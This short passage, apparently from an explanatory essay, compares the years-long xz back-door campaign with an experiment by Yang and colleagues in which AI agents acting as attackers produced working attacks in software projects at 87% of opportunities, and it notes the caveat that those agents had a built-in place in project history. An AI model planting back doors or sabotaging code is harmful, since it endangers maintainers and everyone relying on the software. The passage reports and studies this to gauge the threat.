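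Attackers can use agents as well. The xz attacker needed more than two years to plant the back door. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with long project histories, AI attackers produced a working attack at 87% of their opportunities, typically using tens of thousands of tokens of output. That comparison exaggerates the change, because the xz attacker spent years earning the maintainers' trust, while the AI attackers had a place in the project's history from the start.
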